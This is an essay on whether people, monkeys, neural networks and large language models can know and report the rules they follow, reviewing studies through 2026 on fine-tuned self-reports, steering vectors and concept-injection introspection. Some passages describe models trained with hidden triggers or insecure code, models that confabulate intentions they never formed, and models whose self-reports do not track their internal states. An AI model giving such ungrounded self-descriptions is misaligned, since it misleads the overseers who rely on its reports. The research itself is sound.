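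Later studies mostly support them. *Learning on the IGT* reports that good choices followed knowledge of the decks but not the difference in bodily signals. In *Performance Under Stress*, players in the control group knew enough to choose well after the first block of cards.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as knowing. Bechara and colleagues wanted players to explain the game in their own words. Maia and McClelland asked whether players had any conscious knowledge that could produce good choices. Believing that deck C is better than deck A would be enough. Maia and McClelland's standard is the right one for deciding whether people choose well without knowledge, because a player who can rank the decks correctly doesn't need unconscious guidance, even if she can't explain the ranking.

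But detailed questions may create some of the knowledge they are meant to detect. *Performance Under Stress* warns that regularly asking players to assess the decks may encourage them to think about the game more. Persaud and colleagues found evidence of something like this when they had players bet on each card before turning it over. Players normally began to choose good decks well before they began to bet well. When the researchers asked some players detailed questions after every tenth card, starting with the twentieth, those players' bets improved much sooner, but their choice of decks did not. The questions seem to have changed what players could do with their knowledge. So Maia and McClelland's result is good evidence that players can report useful knowledge when asked, but weaker evidence that unprompted players have already noticed it.

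Pasquali and colleagues point out that players find out whether each bet succeeded as soon as they turn over the card. They could therefore learn to bet well the same way they learned to choose well, without knowing why either worked.

Knowing about the decks is also different from knowing one's own rule. A player might know that deck C pays more in the long run without having noticed that she always goes back to deck D after a loss. Neither set of questions asked players to describe how they chose, so the dispute is about whether they knew the facts that made their rule a good one.

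### Guessing the causes of one's own behaviour

People readily explain why they did something, but their explanations may be guesses. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and choices. On their view, someone who explains her own behaviour usually relies on a general theory of what makes people do such things. Her explanation will be correct if the real cause is also a plausible one, but she hasn't observed that cause.

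In one of the experiments Nisbett and Wilson review, people received painful electric shocks while they did a learning task, and the experimenters then asked them to do it again. Some heard that the research was very important, while others heard only that the experimenter was curious about what would happen. Those given the weaker reason learned better the second time, and their skin reacted less to the shocks. The researchers thought these people had justified going on by deciding that the shocks didn't hurt much. Yet these people didn't *report* significantly less pain than the others. In most of the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, the experiment likewise changed what people did or how their bodies reacted, but not what they said they felt.

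In another study, by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell, people wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had freely chosen to write the essay moved towards the view they had defended. When Bem and McConnell asked them what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion, though people in the control group remembered their earlier opinions accurately.

Nisbett and Wilson also described their own experiment, in which shoppers compared several identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. This case comes closest to an ordinary failure to know one's own rule, because the shoppers' choices tended to fit "take the one on the right" while their explanations described a different rule.

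Nisbett and Wilson's general conclusion is stronger than this evidence supports. In the shock experiment, each person heard only one of the two reasons. To know that the reason had affected her, she would have had to know how the shocks would have felt if she had heard the other one, which she could hardly learn by introspection. Critics also objected that Nisbett and Wilson never clearly defined the mental processes that people supposedly could not access. Bem and McConnell's study avoids the problem with the shock experiment because people only had to remember their own earlier opinion, but its results could reflect poor memory for opinions rather than a general lack of introspection.

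The studies do establish that a confident and sensible explanation is poor evidence that someone has observed her own rule. The woman with the restaurant photographs at least looked at her own behaviour. Someone who explains her choice of stockings by their quality may have looked only at her idea of how people choose stockings. One check is to ask strangers to predict the cause from a description of the situation. If their answers match those of the people who made the choices, the latter needn't depend on the inner state that produced the choice.

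### Monkeys that decline a test

Animals can't explain their choices, but experimenters can let them decide whether to take a test. Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, showed two monkeys an image and later asked them to pick it out from several others. On most trials the monkey could first choose whether to take the test. It got a favourite food for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. If it declined the test, it always got a food it liked less. On the remaining trials it had to take the test.

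Suppose a monkey remembers the image on 60% of trials and otherwise picks at random from four images. When it has to take the test, it should be right 70% of the time (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25). If it declines tests at random, it will also be right on 70% of the tests it chooses to take. If it declines whenever it has forgotten, it will get all of those tests right. Hampton found that his monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen than on tests they had to take, which means they weren't declining at random. Griffin's *Animals know more than we used to think* reports that they were more willing to take the test after 15 to 30 seconds than after two to four minutes.

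That result on its own is easily explained by association, that is, by what the monkey has learned to do in response to certain cues. If long waits usually end in failure, a monkey can learn from its rewards to decline the test after a long wait without knowing anything about its memory. But a monkey that relied only on the length of the wait wouldn't do better on chosen tests than on compulsory ones after the same wait.

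In *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness across multiple generalization tests*, Templer and Hampton (2011) tried six monkeys on new versions of the task, because a monkey that had only learned to respond to particular cues should do badly when those cues change. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a review of such studies, reports that monkeys in these experiments also tended to decline the test when the experimenters hadn't shown them an image. The monkeys then had nothing to remember, although the wait could be as long as usual. They would have needed some reason to decline when the image was missing, even if its absence was itself a visible cue.

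Monkeys can also judge their memory of harder things, such as the order of events. In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018) showed monkeys five images in a row, then two of the five together, and the monkeys had to choose the one that had come first. The monkeys made more mistakes when the two images had appeared close together in the series, and they were also more likely to avoid those tests.

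In another version, monkeys bet after they answer. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes an experiment by Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace. A monkey saw six pictures, tried to pick out one of them from a set of nine, and then touched one of two symbols. One symbol brought a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong, and the other brought a small reward either way. Monkeys chose the risky symbol more often after right answers than after wrong ones. Pigeons have not reliably passed tests of this kind.

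A faint memory may well be just another cue to which the monkey has learned to respond by declining, as a defender of the associative explanation can still argue. But this cue would be inside the monkey, where an observer couldn't see it, and a monkey that has learned to use it has information about its own memory that depends on the memory itself. Hampton (2019) concludes that some monkey metacognition appears to rest on introspection of private states.

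This is a remarkable ability, but it isn't knowledge of a rule. Hampton's monkeys had learned at least two rules: pick the image you saw, and decline if the memory is faint. Declining shows how sure a monkey is about the image it saw. The experiment didn't require the monkey to know that it followed either rule, and it could use both perfectly without representing them. The same is true of the chimpanzees that gave up a guess for half a grape.

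### Was it a mistake, or has the rule changed?

A test of whether an animal knows which rule it has learned requires at least two rules and a way for the animal to indicate one of them. In one common task, monkeys match pictures by colour or by shape, and the experimenter switches between the two rules without warning. *Dissociating Frontal Lobe Lesion Induced Deficits in Rule Value Learning Using Reinforcement Learning Models and a WCST Analog* describes 18 monkeys that had to find the current rule from rewards alone. The rule changed whenever a monkey chose correctly on 85% of 20 consecutive trials. After surgeons removed part of the frontal lobe, the monkeys could still match by colour or shape as long as the rule stayed the same, so following a rule seems separable from finding out which one to follow. Humans do this task better than monkeys. According to *Comparing rapid rule-learning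 strategies in humans and monkeys*, monkeys keep to the old rule for several trials longer than humans after a switch, mainly because they respond less to failure.

Monkeys in this task only pick pictures and never have to indicate the rule separately. Sarafyazd and Jazayeri (2019), in *Hierarchical reasoning by neural circuits in the frontal cortex*, added that step. Their two monkeys watched two flashes 530 to 1,170 milliseconds apart and had to judge whether the gap was shorter or longer than 850 milliseconds. Under one rule, a monkey had to look towards the second flash if the gap was short and away from it if the gap was long. The other rule was the reverse. Before the flashes, the monkey reported which rule was in force by looking at a blue or a red target. It got a reward only if both the report and the time judgment were right.

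The rule changed without warning after 16 trials on average. When a monkey got no reward, it might have misjudged the gap, or the rule might have changed. Sarafyazd and Jazayeri compare this to someone who gets a poor result from a recipe and wonders whether to blame the recipe or her own cooking. She has more reason to suspect the recipe if she is a good cook.

Bayes' rule shows how large the difference can be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the rule has just changed, and that a monkey using the old rule after a change always goes unrewarded. If the rule hasn't changed, the monkey misjudges 5% of easy gaps and 40% of hard ones. One unrewarded trial with an easy gap then makes it 69% likely that the rule has changed:

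0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.69

After one failure with a hard gap the probability is only 22%, and after two in a row it is 41%.

Both monkeys behaved broadly this way. They were more likely to report a new rule after failing on an easy gap than on a hard one, and after two failures than after one. Sarafyazd and Jazayeri tried modelling this with a fixed probability of switching rules after each failure, regardless of how hard the gap was, but the model fitted badly. A model that added up evidence from each failure, weighted by confidence, fitted much better, though they also had to allow for the monkeys' tendency to stick with the old rule.

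Activity in the monkeys' anterior cingulate cortex, an area in the frontal lobe, tracked how strongly recent failures suggested that the rule had changed, and predicted whether the monkey would switch. After a random half of the errors, the researchers applied a weak current there, which made a switch more likely. The current had almost no effect in a version of the task where a coloured cue indicated which rule to use. This is good evidence that the monkeys use a state in this area to decide when to change rules.

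These monkeys clearly judged how sure they were about the gap and also used that confidence to decide which rule to report. Their reports also matched what they did next. When Sarafyazd and Jazayeri scored the monkeys' eye movements by the rule each monkey had *reported*, whether or not it was the correct rule, the monkeys did about as well as when a cue showed them the rule.

But the monkeys had to answer which rule would bring a reward, which is a question about the task. Looking at the blue target could mean "I have been following the blue rule", but it could also mean "the blue rule is in force", or simply be how the monkey chose the blue rule for the next step. These usually go together, so the experiment can't separate them. The monkeys had also learned from thousands of rewarded trials which colour went with which rule, so they could label a rule without recognising it in their own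 behaviour.

A direct test would teach the rule and its label separately. An experimenter could teach a monkey to label two rules while it watched films of another monkey following them. She would then train it to follow one of the rules itself, in a new task without labels, and finally offer it both labels. If it chose the right one, it would have recognised its own rule, though perhaps only by remembering what it had done. To test for introspection, she would have to change the rule inside the monkey and ask for the label before the monkey had acted on the new rule. None of these experiments includes either test. Sarafyazd and Jazayeri's comes closest, because their monkeys had two rules and reported one separately from following it.

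### A network that bets on another network

Pasquali and colleagues wanted to know what a system would need to bet well on its own answers. They observe that an ordinary network can learn the structure of a grammar and use it to predict letters, but that this is only knowledge *in* the system, in Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's sense. So they built networks with two parts, one that does a task and one that bets on whether the first part did it correctly.

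In the grammar version, the first part learns to reproduce the strings it receives. It reproduces grammatical strings more accurately than ungrammatical ones, so its output can be used to tell them apart. The second part compares the first part's input and output, position by position, and uses the differences to choose a high or low bet. Pasquali and colleagues first trained both parts on random patterns. They then wiped what the first part had learned, kept the second part's connections fixed, and trained the first part on the grammar. The second part therefore had to bet on a grammar it had not been trained on.

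Fifteen briefly trained networks stood for people who hadn't heard the rules, and 15 networks trained for longer stood for people who had. The briefly trained networks sorted 72% of strings correctly and made the better bet, high when right and low when wrong, on 56% of trials. The networks trained for longer sorted 98% correctly and made the better bet on 65% of trials.

Pasquali and colleagues say that this fits the human results, but it fits only loosely. Persaud's learners bet much better after they heard the rules, even though they sorted slightly fewer strings correctly because the researchers had made the test harder. The networks, by contrast, bet better after they had become far more accurate. A network that was right 98% of the time could have made the better bet on 98% of trials by always betting high, so these networks bet low far too often. Longer training is also an odd substitute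 for being told the rules. Pasquali and colleagues used it because nobody can tell such a network what the rules are.

Pasquali and colleagues' network for the gambling task has a different design. The betting part takes as its input the inner activity of the part that chooses cards, and the two learn together, with feedback on every bet. When the betting part learned slowly, the network chose well before it bet well, as people do. When the betting part learned faster, this lag shrank, as it does when experimenters ask players detailed questions. Pasquali and colleagues don't think this network represents how accurate its own knowledge is, because its bets are tied to the particular task it learned. They also say that none of their networks is conscious.

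Metamemory is knowledge of one's own memory, and the networks model only half of what some psychologists mean by it. According to *Evolution of metamemory based on self-reference to own memory in artificial neural network with neuromodulation*, Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens described metamemory as one level of a system monitoring and controlling another. Pasquali's betting part monitors the other part but can't make it process a string again or change its answer. Hampton's monkeys had some control, since they could avoid a test they expected to fail.

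A more basic limitation is that the betting part contains nothing about the grammar. It was trained on random patterns, and it could go on betting in the same way if the grammar were replaced with another. Pasquali and colleagues see this as an advantage, since people don't have to relearn how to judge their confidence each time they take up a new task. This makes the network a reasonable model of knowing how sure one is, but its bets can't show which grammar the other part has learned.

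## Language models that report what they were trained to do

Nobody could ask Pasquali's networks which grammar they had learned, because the networks had no language. Large language models learn mainly by predicting the next word in huge amounts of human writing, so a researcher can teach one a rule purely by example and then ask the model in English what it does. The usual way to teach the rule is fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a narrower set of examples.

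In January 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported doing this with attitudes to risk. They fine-tuned models on choices between a risky option and a safe one, where the answer was always the risky option but nothing labelled it as risky. When asked about themselves afterwards, the models tended to describe themselves as risk-seeking. Risk-seeking is only a broad tendency, and in *Self-Interpretability* Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) wanted to know whether a model could report a rule in detail.

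### A hundred choosers with random tastes

Plunkett and colleagues made up 100 choosers, each with a different kind of thing to choose. Macbeth chose between condos, for instance, and Thor between refrigerators. A chooser's options always differed in the same five features, such as floor area and ceiling height for condos. The researchers gave each chooser a random weight between −100 and 100 for each feature. To score an option, they multiplied each feature by its weight and added up the results. The chooser always took the option with the higher score.

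Suppose Macbeth's weights are −60 for floor area and 20 for ceiling height, and two condos differ in nothing else. The first is larger by half the range that floor areas can take, and its ceiling is higher by the whole range. The first condo's score minus the second's is then:

−60 × 0.5 + 20 × 1 = −10

So Macbeth takes the second condo.

The researchers fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each chooser, or 5,000 in all. The examples never mentioned the weights. The researchers then had the models make new choices and worked out from these which weights the models were using. Those weights were close to the intended ones, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

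In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model to imagine choosing as Macbeth and to report only how heavily it was weighting each feature. The table gives the correlations between the weights the models reported and the weights the fine-tuned models used.

| Who was reporting | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Model without fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model fine-tuned on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
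| Model also trained in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one set of numbers that the other accounts for. GPT-4o's reports therefore accounted for about 29% of the variation in its weights before it was trained to report them, and about 55% afterwards. The researchers trained it on the correct weights for half the choosers and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves.

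The models couldn't have done this by guessing what people generally like, since Macbeth was as likely to want a low ceiling as a high one. The near-zero figures for the untuned models confirm this. They also couldn't have looked back at their choices, as the woman with the restaurant photographs did, because they never chose and reported in the same conversation.

Training in reporting also helped with 100 new choosers whose tastes the models had to imagine, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. The correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because the same common sense about cereal could produce both the choice and the report, and training may just have taught the models to express it on the right scale.

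For comparison, the highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of in people is about 0.80. They don't claim that their models introspected. Fine-tuning on the choices might, as a side effect, have disposed the models to report the right weights without introspecting.

### When accurate reports appear

Both of those models date from 2024. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen3, a family of open models whose internal workings researchers can examine. The models they used had from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Models of every size learned to choose well, with correlations of about 0.9 between the weights they used in choosing and the intended ones. But in this comparison only the largest model showed signs of learning to report its new weights.

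Even the largest model learned to report much later than it learned to choose. In a longer study of that model, the weights it used early in training correlated 0.82 with the intended ones, but its reports correlated only 0.25 with the weights it used. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything. For the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the correlation between reports and weights used ended up noticeably below zero, so these models tended to report liking features that they chose against. Atkinson and colleagues can't explain this. They also tried two models from another family, Gemma-4, and found strong reporting only in the larger one.

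So a learner can have a rule and a good command of English without being able to put the rule into words. Part of the difference seems to be where the rule is stored. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the learned preferences sat about five or six layers earlier in the version that reported accurately than in the version that didn't. When the researchers took a 14-billion-parameter model that normally reported badly and trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, its reports became markedly better. They suggest that a preference must be in place early enough for the model to use its existing ability to put things into words. This is close to what Clark and Karmiloff-Smith meant by knowledge *in* a system becoming knowledge *to* the system, except that the model may only have moved the knowledge, without representing it in a new way.

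Atkinson and colleagues also looked for a shared cause of choices and reports. They trained 32 pairs of models to choose for a single character. Both models in each pair chose well, but only one reported accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each part of what it had newly learned contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns were more alike in the models that reported accurately, with an average similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 in the others, where 1 would mean identical patterns.

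To check this, they switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the other task came back. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same amount. This is good evidence that the accurate reports often drew on the same stored preferences as the choices. But the similarity scores of the two groups overlapped, and some accurate models scored low. These might be what the researchers call "correct confabulators", models that give the right answer without using the preferences they describe.

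### One push in one direction

For simpler rules, the shared cause may be very simple. A model's activity at any layer is a long list of numbers, and researchers can add the same list to it every time. They call the added list a steering vector because it pushes the activity in one direction. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that fine-tuning often does little more than add a steering vector.

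They fine-tuned a model with 12 billion parameters by training a small add-on, called an adapter, and leaving the rest unchanged. They looked at what the adapter added to the model's activity on a training example and on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The adapter nearly always pushed the activity along the same line. When they trained a single fixed vector instead of an adapter, the model reported its attitude to risk at least as accurately. In a model trained to play safe, the words most closely aligned with the push included "cautious", "lowering" and a Chinese word for "reduce", but also "clarinet", which has no clear connection to risk.

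Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, used the smallest possible adapter at a single layer. If x is the layer's input, this adapter changes the output by

α(a · x)b

where α is a fixed scaling factor and training sets the vectors a and b. The input affects only the size of the change, which always lies along b. A model with this adapter described itself as risk-seeking in 100% of its answers. Another model, which had learned to write insecure code, admitted this in 85% of its answers, against 82% with a much larger adapter. One fixed vector did about as well, at 100% and 87%. The small adapter and the vector also gave accurate reports more than half the time in a game where the model tries to get someone to say a secret word, though a large adapter did somewhat better.

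The vectors for different rules had little in common. Adding the risk vectors to a model produced the right self-report about insecure code only 18–22% of the time, and adding the code vectors produced the right self-report about risk 10–11% of the time. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that models may adopt separate "self-aware personas" for different situations and have no unified self-awareness.

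A push towards risk could explain both the choices and the self-reports without the model examining itself. The push would make the model more likely to gamble and to answer "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety. Similarly, a man with a tune stuck in his head may hum it, and may also name it when asked for a song title. His answer correctly indicates what is in his head, but he can give it without thinking about his own mind.

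This explanation doesn't account so easily for Macbeth and Thor. One fixed push applies equally to every chooser, and it is hard to see how it could encode 500 unrelated weights. The results of Plunkett and colleagues therefore probably need a more complicated explanation, but that explanation wouldn't have to involve any more self-examination.

The model that calls itself risk-seeking does better than one might expect on the five requirements for recognising one's own rule. Its behaviour fits the rule. One inner state produces that behaviour, which researchers can show by adding the corresponding vector to an untuned model. The state also affects the model's answers to questions, so the model uses it for more than choosing. The model even passes the test of secretly changing someone's rule and asking her about it before she has acted on it, since an untuned model with the added vector describes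 its new tendency before making any choices.

It is still unclear whether the model represents the rule as its own. The push may only bring the idea of risk into whatever the model is doing. One could test this by asking the model whether its user, or some other model, prefers risk to safety. If it described everyone as risk-seeking, its description of itself would be right only by luck. If it has no representation of the rule as its own, nothing meets the last requirement either, because only its *answer* depends on the push.

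The question about Macbeth is slightly different because the researchers asked the model to imagine that it was Macbeth. Someone who had read 50 of his choices might work out what he liked, choose condos for him and describe his tastes, without necessarily knowing anything about how she makes her own choices.

### Lindsey's four criteria

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, set a stricter standard for self-reports. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a model shows introspective awareness if its description of its own internal state meets four criteria:

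- **Accuracy:** the description is true.
- **Grounding:** the description depends causally on the state, and would be different if the state were different.
- **Internality:** this dependence doesn't run through the model's own earlier output, which an observer could also read.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model has registered a fact about its state before or while describing it, and isn't just turning the state directly into words.

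The reports about Macbeth and the other choosers are moderately accurate, and they meet the third criterion because the models couldn't see their own choices. Grounding is less certain. The weights were random, so the reports must depend on the training somehow. But training might have stored Macbeth's tastes twice, once to steer choices and once to supply reports, in which case changing the first copy wouldn't change the reports. Atkinson and colleagues' evidence of shared parts makes this less likely for models that learned to report without being taught.

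Models trained to report on their own states may give accurate reports that don't depend on those states. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small models to report how active one of their own units was at a particular word. The models did very well on new text, but when the researchers changed the unit's value while the model was running, in many cases the report did not change. The model had apparently learned to estimate the unit's activity from other signals that correlated with it. Training on examples in which the researchers had changed the unit's value fixed most of this, but the models still couldn't report on units they hadn't been trained on. GPT-4o's rise from 0.54 to 0.74 came from training on correct answers alone, so it is weaker evidence that the model's reports depend on what they describe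 than that they became more accurate.

None of the fine-tuning experiments shows that a model meets the fourth criterion. In the simplest cases, the single push is the kind of direct translation that the criterion excludes.

Lindsey planted a state in a model and asked about it indirectly. In one example, the planted vector was the difference between a Claude model's activity on text in capital letters and its activity on ordinary text. Lindsey told the model that someone might inject a "thought" into it, added the vector to its activity and asked whether it noticed one. The model answered that it did, and connected the thought with loudness or shouting. The best models tested, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, did something like this about 20% of the time.

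A push towards "bread" would explain why a model says "bread", but not why it answers "yes" when asked whether it has noticed an unexpected thought. For that, something in the model must first register the push. Lindsey considers this indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation but accepts that the experiments don't demonstrate one.

In another experiment, the researcher wrote an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply and then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. The model normally said the word was an accident. If the researcher had also added the "bread" vector to its activity from before the reply, it said the word was intended. Its answer therefore depended on an earlier internal state as well as on the text. But it also claimed an intention it had never formed, much like the shoppers who gave the wrong cause for their choice of stockings.

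### What a model notices when something changes

Critics soon questioned how much these results show. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) say that to introspect, a model must use information an outsider couldn't get from the input, and must represent its own states *as* its states. They compare such a model to a program that can obtain descriptions of the values in its memory, whereas most programs only use the values.

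They first re-examined a task in which models had to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input text did as well as the models. When the labels were made unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models did little better than they would have by always giving the most common label. So the models could have succeeded at the original task without any special access to their own activity.

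The injection experiments don't have this flaw, because the text stays the same whether or not the researcher injects anything. But a model might answer "yes" whenever its activity is unusual for any reason. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they used only the wording of the prompt to push the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported an injection on these trials too, even when instructed to distinguish the two cases.

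This shows that the models are poor at telling what caused the disturbance, but they may still have noticed something about themselves. Someone can be right that she is dizzy without knowing whether she is ill or has just been spinning. The stronger objection is that a system could print "my activations were altered" whenever its activity passed some threshold and, like a smoke alarm, not represent that activity as its own.

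Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models often detect an injected concept without being able to identify it. They tested two very large open models on 821 concepts. One of them, Qwen, detected 54% of injections at the best layer but never named the concept correctly more than 14% of the time. When Qwen named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time. If it had detected some of the injected concept's content, its wrong answers should have resembled that concept.

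Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but Qwen had only 30 such trials, so its true false alarm rate could be as high as about 10%. However, at one of the better settings, an injected Qwen also said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it gave either of these answers at that setting, so Lederman and Mahowald still think it detects something. They compare the result to Nisbett and Wilson's view of people, because the model seems to detect that something is odd and then invent an account of what it is.

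The studies of mechanism give the best reason to think that detection is more than a push towards "yes". Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, argued that if detection depended on a single direction d, then for any two concepts A and B, at most one of the injections A − B and B − A should trigger it, because

(A − B) · d = −(B − A) · d

Among pairs of concepts that the model detected well, both injections triggered detection 23.3% of the time. Detection happens when some features of the network, which respond to many different disturbances, suppress later features that would otherwise make the model answer "no".

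This ability came from a particular kind of training. Before the model was trained to act as an assistant, it claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In a second model whose successive versions were public, false alarms disappeared only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Removing the direction associated with refusing requests raised the first model's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, with a false alarm rate of 7.3%. So a model's denial that it notices anything may partly reflect how its trainers taught it to talk.

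In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could find where the injection was. They disturbed one of ten positions in a text, or none, and looked only at the first word of the answer. Three models found the right position 44–66% of the time on average; guessing among the positions would give 10%. One small set of components influenced whether the model reported a disturbance, and another helped select the position. Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an anomaly counts as introspection if it meets Lindsey's criteria.

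But finding the disturbed sentence may be easier than it sounds. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed one of nine sentences and trained a simple classifier to identify which one from the model's activity. In an untrained network, the classifier was right 37% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Early in training it reached 98%, while the model's own answers were still at chance. By the end of training, the model was right 90% of the time. It had learned to report a trace that was there from the start. This is an achievement, but it doesn't imply that the model can report on the rest of its processing.

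The evidence on both sides is compatible if some models have an internal alarm that responds to disturbances and affects their answers but carries little information about what the disturbances are. Such an alarm resembles the feelings of uncertainty that Proust attributes to animals, which also guide action without describing their cause. It would be of limited use to a model for knowing its own rule, because after fine-tuning, following the rule is how the model normally works, so there may be no anomaly to detect.

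*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) is more directly about rules, because it tests what models know about their own policies, meaning how they would respond in various situations. It reports that leading models have privileged access to these policies, though success varies by model and task. But as Singh and colleagues point out about similar work, a model could predict its response by privately working it out. It would still have to work out the rule behind its responses, like the woman who imagines walking into a restaurant.

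### What words contribute

Language gives these models a way to answer, which the rat lacks. Sarafyazd and Jazayeri's monkeys reported a rule another way, by looking at a coloured target. Lindsey notes that people who can't speak or write presumably still introspect, as some animals may. But a monkey has to learn each label through many rewarded trials and can then report only the rules that the experimenter has labelled, whereas a language model can answer questions that nobody prepared it for.

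A language model's vocabulary also comes with concepts it can use to classify what it does. Wang and colleagues suggest that before fine-tuning, a model already has a representation of risk and machinery that uses it for many purposes, including talking about risk, so training only needs to push the model towards that representation. The same may be true of more exact rules. After fine-tuning on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function such as 3x + 2, a model can describe the function in words or code. A network trained only on gambles might make the same risky choices, but it would have no general concept of risk for training to activate, and so nothing it could also apply to other people's choices or to a question about itself.

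These concepts can also make a model's answers misleading. Human writing is full of people describing their own minds, so a model can produce a convincing self-description whether or not it matches anything inside the model. Having the right concepts also doesn't guarantee that a model can combine them into a description of its rule. Wang and colleagues trained models to take risks only when a certain trigger was present. The models learned to do this almost perfectly but couldn't report it. Betley and colleagues had more success getting models to report a similar rule. "I like risk" needs only a subject and one concept, but the trigger rule also includes a condition, as does the rat's rule of going left if the food was last on the left.
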